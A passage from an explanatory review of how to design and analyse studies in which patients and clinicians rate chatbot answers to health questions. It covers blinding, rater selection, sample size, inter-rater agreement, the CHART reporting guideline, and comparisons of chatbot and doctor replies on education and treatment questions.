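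Raters can also judge length directly. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, bariatric patients rated length from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal. The physicians' answers averaged 2.4, which is somewhat short, and the language model's averaged 3.4, which is slightly long. Patients rated the model's answers as more complete, with a score of 4.5 compared with 3.4 for the physicians' answers.

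### What blinding does to the text

Researchers blind raters because people judge a reply differently when they think they know who wrote it. In the Ruben study, for example, scores rose when participants believed a physician had written the reply. But hiding the source often means editing the text.

Ayers and colleagues made a minor edit when they removed statements such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", which give away the source and contain no medical advice. Deleting every disclaimer and every suggestion to see a doctor is a much larger change, and raters would then score an answer that no user has received. In the best answer to the woman on apixaban, for example, an assistant told to delete referrals would cut the advice to call the dental surgery, along with the details she should give and the question she should ask.

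Such cuts could raise or lower scores. An answer without its reminders may seem more confident and less patronising, which would raise its helpfulness score, but a clinician may judge it less safe because it lacks advice on when to get help. Neither score would apply to the chatbot that people use, because its answers include the reminders.

Researchers may be less tempted to edit answers from newer chatbots. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclaimers were very infrequent, particularly in ChatGPT's replies. Researchers who do edit answers should publish both the original and edited versions and have some of the raters score the originals.

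Even careful editing may not hide the source. A rater who has used ChatGPT may recognise its neat structure and the expression of sympathy in its first line, while a greeting like "Hi OP" (forum shorthand for "original poster") points to a person on Reddit. Researchers can check the blinding by asking raters, after scoring, to guess who wrote each reply. With two possible sources, about half the guesses should be right if the blinding worked. If 90% are right, the raters were effectively not blind, and the researchers should report this.

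### Prompts, versions and repeated answers

The wording of a prompt affects the answer, so a chatbot should receive the question as the patient wrote it, including any spelling mistakes. In four of the 20 studies that Jacobs and colleagues reviewed, the researchers told the model to respond as a physician. That may improve the answers, but few patients would think of doing it. To test a tool that a hospital will set up with its own instructions, researchers should use exactly those instructions.

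Researchers must also choose whether to test a model or a product. They can send questions directly to a model through a developer's interface, but patients usually use an app, which may add hidden instructions, search the web or draw on earlier chats. For this reason, *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* (2026) tested five chatbots as products, including their settings, through their official websites. Answers from a developer's interface are easier to reproduce but may differ from what patients see.

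*Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* (2026) points out that the same chatbot name can refer to different underlying models over time. A reader therefore needs the exact version and the date of each query, not just the name "ChatGPT", to know whether a result still applies.

Repeated sampling matters most for safety. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question one time in ten. A researcher who collects one answer has a 90% chance of missing the problem. With five answers the chance is still 0.9⁵, or 59%, and it takes 22 answers to bring it below 10%. Jacobs and colleagues report that ChatGPT's answers to repeated questions were often more than 90% consistent, which still leaves room for dangerous answers at about this rate.

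Patients can't be expected to read 22 answers to every question, so they can rate one or two that the researchers pick at random, while clinicians check the larger sample for errors. If the researchers picked the best answer or regenerated one that looked odd, the ratings would not represent the answers the chatbot usually gives.

Rating a single answer also works poorly when a good reply would start with a question. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, the physicians' first replies were often a series of questions, much like the start of a consultation. The chatbots sometimes asked questions too, but nearly always listed possible explanations as well. If raters score how fully a reply tells the person what they wanted to know, a chatbot that guesses will score higher than a physician who first asks about kidney function.

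Ruben and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding the 12 of the original 195 replies that asked for more information. This simplifies the comparison but removes cases in which the doctor thought the question couldn't be answered yet. For individual treatment questions, a better design would let the exchange continue for a few turns and have people rate the whole conversation. If that is too expensive, researchers can write down the patient's likely details in advance and supply them whenever a chatbot or a doctor asks.

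### Who the raters are

Patients with the condition notice gaps that others miss, such as the lack of advice on where to keep the syringes for a daily injection. But patients recruited at a specialist clinic have often lived with their illness for years and know its vocabulary, so they may find an answer clear that would confuse someone newly diagnosed. Researchers can recruit both newly diagnosed and long-term patients and report how long each rater has had the condition.

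Caregivers are the right raters for questions that caregivers ask, such as those about a child's fever. They are less certain substitutes for adult patients, who may want different information. For example, a daughter may want to know how to keep her father safe at home, while he wants to know whether he can still drive.

Paid online panels are fast and large, and researchers can ask their members to imagine being the patient, but inattention is a problem. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and excluded about four in ten, keeping the 1,454 who passed an attention check, remembered who had supposedly written the reply and accurately summarised the patient's question. The remaining participants were 42 years old on average, and all were fluent in English. Such checks are necessary, but they also remove people who read carefully and still struggled to understand, and those people's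 views matter if the chatbot is for the general public.

Students are easy to find and can do well-defined coding work, as the 11 undergraduates who scored the replies for Ruben and colleagues did. But most are young, healthy and good at reading, so they are a poor choice for judging whether an answer would help an 80-year-old man with heart failure.

Raters' health literacy, their ability to find, understand and use health information, is worth measuring separately because it can reverse a result. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, all the replies were well above the average American reading level, and the chatbots' were harder to read than the physicians'. Graduates may rate the extra detail highly, while people who read less easily struggle to follow it. If raters complete a short literacy screen first, researchers can report the two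 groups separately.

Wang and colleagues found in their review that English answers were generally more accurate and complete than Chinese ones, so a good score in English can't be assumed to hold in another language. The questions and answers should be in the language that the intended users write in, and the raters should work in that language too, because ratings of a translated answer partly reflect the quality of the translation.

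Most recruitment methods miss some of the same people: those who are very ill, rarely go online, have dementia or poor sight, or don't speak the majority language. They can easily miss older adults too. Researchers can reach some of these people through clinics, by telephone or with large-print forms.

### How often patients take part

Most raters of answers written for patients are not patients themselves. The raters in the 20 studies that Jacobs and colleagues reviewed included 93 health professionals and 31 patients, along with a few researchers and others. One study had 42 raters, so most of the patients may have been in very few studies.

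A larger review, *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), found the same imbalance across 71 studies in which people judged a model's health answers. All but one of the studies tested a version of ChatGPT. In 51 of the 71, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty. Only nine studies mixed clinicians with other people, who could be students or researchers as well as patients. All nine were among the 45 studies on public health topics, such as patient education; the other 26 studies covered clinical topics. Most panels in both groups had five members or fewer.

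Evidence from ordinary use is even rarer. Of the 286 studies Wang and colleagues reviewed, 184 evaluated chatbot output, typically answers to prompts that researchers had written. Only seven documented how people used a chatbot without a researcher directing them.

### What the reporting guidelines require

Readers can judge these choices only if researchers describe them, and many early papers didn't. The CHART Collaborative (2025), in *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, looked at 137 studies from the first year after ChatGPT's release. Fewer than 40% reported basic facts such as the date of the queries or the number of chat sessions. The group then surveyed 531 specialists and others with an interest in the field, and a panel of 48 people, including four patient partners, agreed on a checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems called the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool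 (CHART). The following are most relevant to a study with patient raters.

| Design choice | What CHART asks researchers to report |
|---|---|
| Questions | The source of the prompts, who developed them, whether patients or the public helped, and the full text |
| Model | Name, exact version, and date of release or last update |
| Collecting answers | Route of access, date and place of each query, whether each prompt had its own chat session, and every answer in full |
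| Standard of success | The reference that defines a good answer |
| Raters | Their number and characteristics, any patient or public involvement, and whether they were blind to the source |
| Analysis | How the researchers chose the sample size, and any test of whether answers were reproducible |
| Harm | The results of a check for harmful, biased or misleading answers |

A companion paper, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), explains that separate chat sessions matter because earlier messages can influence later answers, and that the exact version matters because a developer may update a model without announcing it. To check that blinded raters are judging fairly, the paper also suggests including answers that the researchers have deliberately made better or worse and seeing how the raters score them.

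CHART covers studies that put questions to a chatbot and evaluate the answers. For randomised trials and studies that follow patients over time, its developers recommend using CHART alongside the established guideline for that type of study. CHART doesn't prescribe which qualities to rate. To help organise these, Hua, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Standardizing and Scaffolding Health Care AI-Chatbot Evaluation*, merged 11 existing evaluation frameworks into a list of 271 questions, with advice from patients, clinicians and others. The list is useful for selecting questions, but it is too long for a patient to answer in full about a single reply.

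A study can complete the CHART checklist without being well designed. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* (2026) evaluated how safe the answers would be for patients to read. It followed the guideline but enrolled no patients. CHART's flow diagram has a space for the number of patient or public evaluators, and a study still complies if that number is zero.

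## Sample size, agreement between raters and ceiling effects

Researchers following CHART should report how they chose the sample size. Some just use enough questions to cover a topic, but a few short calculations can show in advance whether a study is large enough to answer its main question.

### How precise a percentage is

Lay raters judged 80.3% of Med-PaLM's 140 answers helpful, but another 140 questions would have given a somewhat different figure. The *standard error* is the typical size of such chance variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(p(1 − p)/n) for a proportion p of n answers.

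If the ratings are independent, the standard error for a result of 80.3% from 140 answers is √(0.803 × 0.197 / 140) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 6.6 points here, so it runs from 73.7% to 86.9%. Halving that margin would take four times as many answers, or 560, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

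Researchers can also solve the formula for the number of questions they need. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot*, a study of drug questions in Thai, used an earlier finding that 26% of ChatGPT's answers were satisfactory. From this, the researchers calculated that they needed at least 53 questions for a margin of error of 10 percentage points with 90% confidence. They used 76, which is just enough for 95% confidence.

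### What a ceiling effect costs

Comparing two sources takes more answers than describing one. *Power* is the chance that a study will detect a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The number of answers needed from each source is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true percentages, written as proportions. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the usual 5% significance level with 80% power. For Med-PaLM's helpfulness against the clinicians', the bracket is 0.158 + 0.081 and the gap is 0.108, which gives about 160 answers per group. The table applies the same formula to the other lay ratings in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, again as an illustration with independent ratings.

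| Comparison | Lay rating | Percentages | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM | Helpful | 60.6 and 80.3 | 80 |
| Med-PaLM and clinicians | Helpful | 80.3 and 91.1 | 160 |
| Flan-PaLM and Med-PaLM | Addresses the intent | 90.8 and 94.4 | 830 |
| Med-PaLM and clinicians | Addresses the intent | 94.4 and 95.9 | 3,200 |

With 140 answers per group, a study would have about a 74% chance of detecting the difference in helpfulness between Med-PaLM and the clinicians, but only a 9% chance of detecting the difference in intent.

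The intent scores show a ceiling effect because they are so close to 100% that better answers have little room to score higher. The gap on intent is about one-seventh the size of the gap on helpfulness. The sample-size formula divides by the square of the gap, so this difference alone would mean that measuring intent requires about 50 times as many answers as measuring helpfulness. Scores near 100% also vary less, which reduces the requirement to 20 times as many.

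The main outcome should be one on which a good answer can score clearly higher than a decent one. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, bariatric patients gave the physicians' answers 4.6 out of 5 for clarity, so the language model, which scored 4.8, could have led by at most 0.4 points. The physicians scored lower on completeness, which left more room for a difference, and the model led by 1.1 points. Researchers can check for ceiling effects in a pilot, but they should name the main outcome before they see the full study's results. If they mainly care about intent, they can keep it as the main outcome and use harder messages, such as ones that contain two questions.

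The standard error formula is unreliable when a score reaches 100%. In *Exploring ChatGPT effectiveness in addressing direct patient queries on colorectal cancer screening*, ten patients found the answers trustworthy in 100% of cases. The formula gives this result a margin of error of zero, as if it were certain. But even if 26% of all patients would distrust an answer, ten patients chosen at random would all trust it about one time in 20.

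### Many ratings from few people

The calculations so far assume that ratings are independent. But one person usually scores many answers, and a generous rater is generous throughout. *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,000 patient ratings of answers from GPT-4 and 2,000 of answers from physicians on a German health website. Only 64 patients supplied them, so each rated about 31 answers from each source on average.

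Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, explain how to correct for similarity among ratings from the same person. The *design effect* is 1 + (m − 1) × correlation, where m is the number of ratings per person and the correlation measures how alike one person's ratings are. Dividing the total number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative.

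Assume the correlation is 0.1, meaning that a tenth of the variation in scores comes from differences between people. The design effect for GPT-4's ratings is then 1 + 30.25 × 0.1, or about 4, so the 2,000 ratings are equivalent to roughly 500 independent ones and the margin of error doubles. If the correlation were 0.05, they would be equivalent to about 800, and if it were 0.3, about 200.

Recruiting more people helps more than asking the same people for more ratings. If 200 patients had each rated ten answers from GPT-4, the same 2,000 ratings would have given as much information as about 1,050 independent ratings. Killip and colleagues give a similar example from a trial in which doctors recruit their own patients. Sixteen doctors with ten patients each give slightly more statistical power than four doctors with 80 each, even though the total number of patients is half as large.

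The correction also widens the margin of error in the first calculation. If the five lay raters in the Med-PaLM study shared the 140 answers equally, each rated 28. With the same assumed correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.7 and the margin of error around 80.3% grows from 6.6 percentage points to almost 13.

Clustering doesn't overturn the main result from Armbruster and colleagues. Patients rated GPT-4's answers 4.04 out of 5 for usefulness and the physicians' answers 2.98. Even if we counted only one rating per patient for each source and assumed a standard deviation of 1.2, the gap would be about five standard errors. The researchers also averaged the scores for each question before comparing the sources, rather than treating the 2,000 ratings as independent.

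Answers to the same question are also clustered. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Chatbots in Preventive Medicine*, five chatbots answered the same 15 questions. The researchers calculated that they needed 70 answers and collected 75, but they acknowledge that these represent only 15 independent questions. *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* used 224 participants but only one pair of answers. Its ratings can measure those two answers precisely, but they provide very little evidence about how the same sources would answer another question.

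Collecting more answers to each question reduces the standard error only up to a point. In Miller's example, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Even an unlimited number would cut it by only two thirds, because the choice of questions would still add variance.

### Mixed models

A *mixed model* can account for differences between raters and between questions at the same time. In a simple version, each score is the sum of an overall average, the effect of the source (chatbot or doctor), the rater's generosity, the ease of the question and a leftover amount. The model estimates how much raters and questions vary, and uses this to calculate the uncertainty in the effect of the source. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) uses a mixed model with separate terms for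 each conversation and each rater.

Mixed models also make use of matched comparisons. When the same person rates both sources, the rater's leniency cancels out of the difference, and when both sources answer the same question, much of the question's difficulty cancels out too. If Med-PaLM's and the clinicians' scores on the same question had a correlation of 0.3, detecting the difference in helpfulness would take about 115 questions instead of 160. *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* (Ozcan and Allaf, 2026) used this kind of matching to compare Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same 60 scenarios.

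Some people like a chatbot's style much more than others do, so the model should also let the effect of the source vary from rater to rater. Ignoring these differences makes results look more certain than they are. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's behaviour across items made differences less statistically significant and raised the number of ratings needed to detect them. The logistic version of the model suits yes/no items, and the ordinal version suits scales with a few labelled options. With a panel of five patients, no version can reliably estimate how much patients vary.

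### What an agreement score measures

Researchers usually summarise agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance from raters and chance)

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1 means that raters agree perfectly, and a value near 0 means that their scores are almost no help in telling which answers are better. In the Shanghai dental study, Lv and colleagues reported an ICC of 0.586 for five lay users and 0.715 for five dentists. If these values describe single ratings, about 59% of the variation in lay scores came from the answers and 41% from raters and chance. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) classes values below 0.5 as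 poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent, so both groups' agreement was moderate.

The lay users rated intent and helpfulness, while the dentists rated appropriateness, completeness and harmlessness, so comparing their agreement doesn't show that lay people are less reliable judges. Agreement can depend heavily on the item. In *CDTD-Agent*, 30 senior clinicians rated advice on one diabetes case, and their ICC ranged from 0.045 to 0.771 across eight qualities.

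Ceiling effects also lower the ICC by reducing the variance between answers. If that variance is 1.0 and the variance from raters and chance is 0.7, the ICC is 0.59. A more varied set of answers might raise the variance between answers to 2.0 and the ICC to 0.74, even though the raters were no more consistent. The lay scores in Shanghai averaged around 9 out of 10 for every source, so a lack of variety could explain the whole gap between the lay users and the dentists. In *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Model Interfaces in Third Molar Surgery*, the evaluators put every answer in the same category for diagnosis. They agreed 100% of the time, but the researchers could not calculate kappa, a related measure of agreement, because the ratings did not vary.

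An ICC can describe either one rating or the average of several, and averages are always more reliable. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, report both. Five clinicians rated answers from six chatbots, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for empathy. The ICC was 0.552 for a single rating and 0.860 for the average of all five. Lv and colleagues don't specify which kind they used, and the difference is large:

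| | If the reported ICC is for one rater | If it is for the average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Lay users, one rater | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Lay users, average of five | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Dentists, one rater | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Dentists, average of five | 0.93 | 0.72 |

The conversion uses the Spearman–Brown formula, kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the ICC for one rater and k is the number of raters. For the average score to reach an ICC of 0.8, a new study with similar lay users would need three raters per answer in the first case and 15 in the second.

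Researchers should also specify whether the ICC measures *consistency* or *absolute agreement*. If one rater always scores a point higher than another, their consistency is perfect but their absolute agreement is not. Consistency is enough for ranking chatbots when every rater scores every answer, but a claim that patients rate a chatbot 4 out of 5 depends on absolute agreement.

### When raters have good reason to disagree

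Some disagreement between raters is noise. A tired rater might misread an answer, or someone unsure whether an answer is "moderately" or "very" helpful might choose differently a week later. Clearer labels reduce this noise, and averaging over more raters cancels much of the rest.

Raters also disagree because they need different things. The woman on apixaban might give a technical explanation a 2 while the retired nurse gives it a 5, and both scores are right. The average, 3.5, reflects neither reader's experience. Coaching them until they agree would raise the ICC but hide that the answer works only for people who know the vocabulary. Coaching makes more sense for clinicians rating safety, because they can check their scores against a guideline.

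To check whether disagreement between raters is just noise, researchers can ask them to score a few answers again after a week or two. If raters largely repeat their own scores but still differ from one another, the disagreement is probably more than noise. Researchers can then check whether it is related to health literacy, time since diagnosis or previous use of chatbots, and report the groups separately if it is. Studies with one rater per answer, such as the Med-PaLM study, don't allow these checks because a low score could come from a poor answer or a strict rater.

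### Testing many things at once

Armbruster and colleagues ran four tests of whether sex or age affected patients' ratings, and one found that women rated GPT-4's empathy higher than men did (4.46 against 4.14, P = 0.049). If none of the four effects were real, each test would still have a one in 20 chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%.

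Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest P value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. With four tests the threshold is 0.0125, so the difference between women and men would no longer be significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. Yu and colleagues used it because six chatbots make 15 pairs to compare for each quality rated. The software library *evalci* (2026) can apply either method to every pair of models, not only the pairs a researcher chooses to report. Naming one main outcome in advance reduces the problem because fewer tests need correction.

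### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995) states that misreading non-significant results as evidence of no effect is a far greater problem than significant results that don't matter clinically. This mistake is easy to make with small studies. *Personalizing prostate cancer education for patients using an EHR-Integrated LLM agent* had 15 patients, which gave it 80% power only if the effect was at least about three quarters of a standard deviation. It could easily have missed a smaller but worthwhile benefit.

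Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in safety between the six chatbots they tested (P = 0.726), but they write that this does not establish clinical equivalence. Clinicians judged 39 of ChatGPT's 42 answers safe, compared with 35 of 42 from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. Treating the answers as independent, for illustration, gives a 95% interval for this difference that runs from 4 percentage points in Doubao's favour to 23 in ChatGPT's.

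To show that a chatbot is about as good as a clinician, researchers must set a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest shortfall they would accept, before collecting data. The chatbot passes if the worst value in the 95% confidence interval for the difference is within the margin. For example, Med-PaLM scored 1.5 points below the clinicians on meeting the user's intent. If the ratings are treated as independent, the interval runs from 6.5 points worse to 3.5 points better, so Med-PaLM would fail with a margin of 5 points even though the difference is not statistically significant.

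A ceiling effect makes this test easier to pass. With a 5-point margin and 80% power, a study needs about 1,000 answers per group if both sources truly score 80%, but only about 300 if both score 95%. But at 95%, a 5-point shortfall would double the share of answers that fail, from 5% to 10%, which might be tolerable for helpfulness but not for safety. If 5% of answers from both sources are unsafe and the margin is one point, the study needs about 7,500 answers per group.

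## General information compared with individual treatment questions

If a chatbot explains illnesses well but gives poor help with treatment decisions, a single average rating can hide the difference. *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients* reports results for these two tasks separately. In this study, Xuexue Bai and colleagues compared GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with cancer doctors in China.

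### Messages from cancer patients

Seventeen oncologists supplied 4,257 written consultations with their patients, dating from January 2020 to March 2024. A clinician sorted them by purpose into 2,364 "patient education" consultations, in which patients wanted an explanation of their symptoms or test results, and 1,893 "medical decision-making" consultations, in which they wanted help managing their illness, such as a treatment plan. The researchers gave GPT-4 the patients' side of each exchange and collected its replies.

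Twenty people in treatment for cancer then rated GPT-4's replies and the doctors' original ones, without knowing who had written each one. Two of them rated each consultation on five-point scales for completeness, trustworthiness and empathy, but not for helpfulness. Completeness meant whether the reply fully addressed all of the patient's questions, so it is close to intent fulfilment.

| Patients' ratings, % of replies | GPT-4, education | Doctors, education | GPT-4, decisions | Doctors, decisions |
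|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least moderately complete | 94.8 | 84.3 | 64.7 | 88.1 |
| At least moderately trustworthy | 77.6 | 77.5 | 50.7 | 93.3 |
| Good or better for empathy | 92.3 | 83.7 | 48.5 | 96.9 |

These percentages come from the counts in the paper's tables. The abstract states that patients found 860 of GPT-4's decision-making replies at least moderately trustworthy, but this is a misprint for 960, which matches the stated 50.71%.

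Patients trusted GPT-4 and the doctors equally on education questions, but the doctors scored 43 points higher on treatment decisions. GPT-4's trust score was 27 points lower for decisions than for education, while the doctors' was 16 points higher, so more than a third of the gap came from patients trusting the doctors' treatment advice more than their explanations. Patients who see both replies may also judge one against the other, and a general list of options probably looks worse beside a doctor's specific plan than it would alone.

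Each patient judged about 425 consultations, so the ratings are heavily clustered. If ratings from the same patient had a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the 3,786 ratings of GPT-4's decision-making replies would be equivalent to about 190 independent ones. Even then, the gap in trust would be about ten standard errors.

The two groups, education and decision-making, don't quite match the distinction between general information and individual treatment questions. A request to explain one's own MRI report counted as education, although the answer depends on the person. The study therefore compares explaining a patient's situation with deciding what to do about it. Messages that asked for both an explanation and a treatment plan counted as decision-making, so that group probably contained more messages with several questions, which are harder to answer completely.

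### Errors don't explain the loss of trust

In Bai and colleagues' study, three oncologists judged 96.9% of GPT-4's decision-making replies fully accurate, compared with 92.4% of its education replies. They found potential harm in 2.9% of the decision-making replies and 4.9% of the education ones. These ratings give little support to the study's conclusion that GPT-4 was comparable to doctors in education but notably less accurate in decision-making, where it had to combine a patient's history, examination results and other facts.

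The reported P values, which suggest otherwise, don't match the counts. The table below shows P values recalculated from the counts with the chi-square test that the paper names, using all three levels of each rating.

| Oncologists' ratings | GPT-4, % | Doctors, % | Reported P | Recalculated P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate, education | 92.4 | 95.1 | 0.39 | 0.0008 |
| Fully accurate, decisions | 96.9 | 98.0 | <0.001 | 0.095 |
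| Safe, education | 95.1 | 96.4 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Safe, decisions | 97.1 | 98.5 | 0.08 | 0.007 |

The accuracy of GPT-4 and the doctors differs clearly in education, although the paper reports no difference there. The evidence for a difference in decision-making is borderline, with a P value of 0.03 when the two lower levels, "partially accurate" and "inaccurate", are merged.

A paired test would suit these data better, because GPT-4 and a doctor answered the same messages. It could bring the P value for decision-making below 0.001, but only if the two mostly erred on the same messages. It can't support the education result, where GPT-4 gave 180 imperfect replies and the doctors gave 117. Even if they never erred on the same message, which is the case least favourable to finding a difference, a paired test would give a P value of about 0.0003.

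The paper describes GPT-4 and the doctors as similarly safe in decision-making, but GPT-4 gave 54 potentially harmful replies and the doctors gave 28.

Errors were also too rare to explain most of the patients' low ratings. Patients rated 933 of GPT-4's decision-making replies as less than moderately trustworthy, but the oncologists found errors in only 59. The oncologists therefore considered at least 874 of the replies that patients distrusted fully accurate.

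The two panels disagreed just as sharply about completeness. The oncologists rated 97.6% of GPT-4's decision-making replies fully complete, whereas the patients rated only 15.4% mostly or fully complete. The oncologists checked for clinically important omissions, while the patients checked whether the reply answered everything the person had asked. A reply that correctly describes three treatments but doesn't help the person choose between them could therefore seem complete to the oncologists but not to the patients.

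The researchers' editing may have made this worse, because they deleted GPT-4's recommendations to seek professional advice. The doctors' replies needed no such cuts.

### Bowel disease and medication questions

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication*, found a similar but much smaller difference. They collected questions from 78 patients and 10 specialists at a Shanghai hospital and kept the ten most common on each of three topics. GPT-4o and senior gastroenterologists answered them in 2024. Ten patients, who didn't know the source, gave each answer a single score from 1 to 5 for how easy to understand and how helpful it was.

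| Patients' mean score | GPT-4o | Gastroenterologists | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic knowledge | 4.61 | 4.35 | 0.124 |
| Treatment | 4.21 | 4.54 | 0.040 |
| Daily management | 4.28 | 4.39 | 0.343 |

The treatment result alone is weak because it is no longer significant after Holm's correction for four comparisons, including the overall one. The researchers did not separately test whether the gap changes between topics. GPT-4o was 0.26 points ahead on basic knowledge and 0.33 behind on treatment, a swing of 0.59. If the four sets of ten scores were independent, that swing would be about 2.8 standard errors. This is better evidence than either comparison alone, although it comes from picking the two topics that differ most.

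As in the cancer study, the experts' scores showed no matching drop. On treatment questions, five gastroenterologists gave GPT-4o's answers 4.40 for accuracy and the doctors' answers 4.43.

Most of the treatment questions were general, such as "What is upadacitinib?" and "Can corticosteroids be used for a long time?" Only a few, like "How do I choose the right biologic for me?", clearly depended on the patient. The gastroenterologists had no more information about the asker than GPT-4o did, so missing personal facts can't explain why patients preferred the doctors' answers. Patients commented that the doctors' answers were shorter and more focused.

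*Human vs. artificial intelligence* compared physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to 70 consecutive questions sent to a drug information centre at Hannover Medical School in 2023. Of these questions, 68 concerned a particular patient. Three doctors rated the physicians' answers at a median of 5 out of 5 and those from GPT-3.5, then the free version of ChatGPT, at 2. Depending on the rater, 33% to 56% of ChatGPT's answers contained a factual error, compared with 6% to 17% of the physicians' answers.

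The researchers suggest that ChatGPT may have done badly because the questions were about individuals, but the study can't show this because it had only two general questions for comparison. ChatGPT's worst errors were mistakes of general knowledge. It described tazobactam, which is given with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. It also recommended checking direct oral anticoagulants, such as apixaban, with the INR, a clotting test that is unsuitable for them.

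The comparison also put ChatGPT at a disadvantage. Physicians typically spent 30 minutes to two hours on an answer, and a senior colleague approved each answer. The raters, who were among the study's authors, recognised ChatGPT's answers at least 98% of the time.

### Low expert scores for broad treatment questions

Clinicians sometimes rate chatbot answers about treatment lower than answers on any other topic. In Lindsay, Shenoy and colleagues (2026), *Physician Perspectives on ChatGPT-4o as a Patient Resource for Abdominal Cancer Surgeries*, seven surgeons rated GPT-4o's answers to 28 questions. The answers about staging and treatment scored lowest for accuracy (3.29 out of 5), quality and actionability.

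But these were general questions, such as "What are the different stages and treatments for pancreatic cancer?" The highest-scoring answers, which averaged 3.83 for accuracy, were mainly to questions from a person who had just had surgery. In one, the person described a burning pain when urinating and asked what to do. The answer received a median accuracy score of 4.5.

Two other studies fit this pattern. In *Publicly Accessible Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions About Spondylodiscitis* (Ardelt, Schiffelholz and colleagues, 2026), seven surgeons rated answers from GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini to ten questions about a spinal infection. Answers to "How is spondylodiscitis treated?" scored lowest, at 2.7, and answers to a question about complications scored highest, at 3.4. Each topic had only one question, so the difference may reflect only those two questions. Across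 all ten questions, the surgeons most often complained that the answers gave too little information. In *The potential utility of CHATGPT4.0 as an AI assistant*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, experts rated GPT-4's accuracy at 3.67 out of 5 on the treatment options and 4.33 on what low-grade dysplasia in a patient's own results meant.

A question's breadth may explain these scores better than whether it is personal. Covering every stage and treatment of pancreatic cancer would take a textbook chapter, and a specialist can always find something missing. Someone with a burning pain after surgery needs only to be told to call the surgical team. A question about adjusting a dose for a patient with kidney disease is just as personal but much harder, because the answer depends on several facts at once.

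### Studies that found no drop

*A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases* (Kremer, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found no significant difference in patients' ratings between five topics, one of which covered treatment, safety and monitoring. Patients rated the answers for empathy, comprehensibility and trustworthiness. German patient organisations had supplied the 20 most important questions about each of four rheumatic diseases, and ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Google Search answered them in 2025.

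The newer models may have closed the gap, but the study is weak evidence for this. Only five patients rated the answers for each disease, and their ratings agreed poorly, with a single-rater intraclass correlation between 0.07 and 0.20. The questions were frequently asked ones, chosen to suit many patients, and the study had no doctors' answers for comparison. Kremer and colleagues mention earlier work by Forte and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 was preferred to rheumatologists on some topics, including treatment strategy.

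Dental studies are similar. Lay scores in the Shanghai study were uniformly high, and *The evaluation of tooth whitening from a perspective of artificial intelligence* found no significant difference in usefulness across five topics, including safety and contraindications. But no answer was rated "not useful" and 68% were rated "very useful", so a ceiling effect could have hidden a difference.

*Professional Quality and Empathy of Responses Provided by AI and Dentists* includes some personal questions. Fifty patients rated the answers for empathy from 1 to 4. On a question about what to do after a week of sharp pain in the upper jaw, ChatGPT scored 3.28, while three groups of dentists scored between 1.28 and 2.78. On a question about how to protect teeth from decay, ChatGPT scored 3.04 and the least experienced dentists 3.06. Chatbots therefore don't always score lower than clinicians on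 empathy when someone asks what to do, although GPT-4's empathy ratings fell sharply in the cancer study. The dentists did not know these patients, while the oncologists were often writing to people they had treated for years.

### Missing personal facts

Bai and colleagues point out that the oncologists' existing patients often left out their treatment history because they assumed, correctly, that their doctor knew it. When such a patient writes about nausea and poor appetite, the doctor thinks of chemotherapy or the tumour as the cause, while a chatbot may suggest dietary changes. GPT-4 also couldn't ask for more information, because the researchers fed it messages from a finished conversation.

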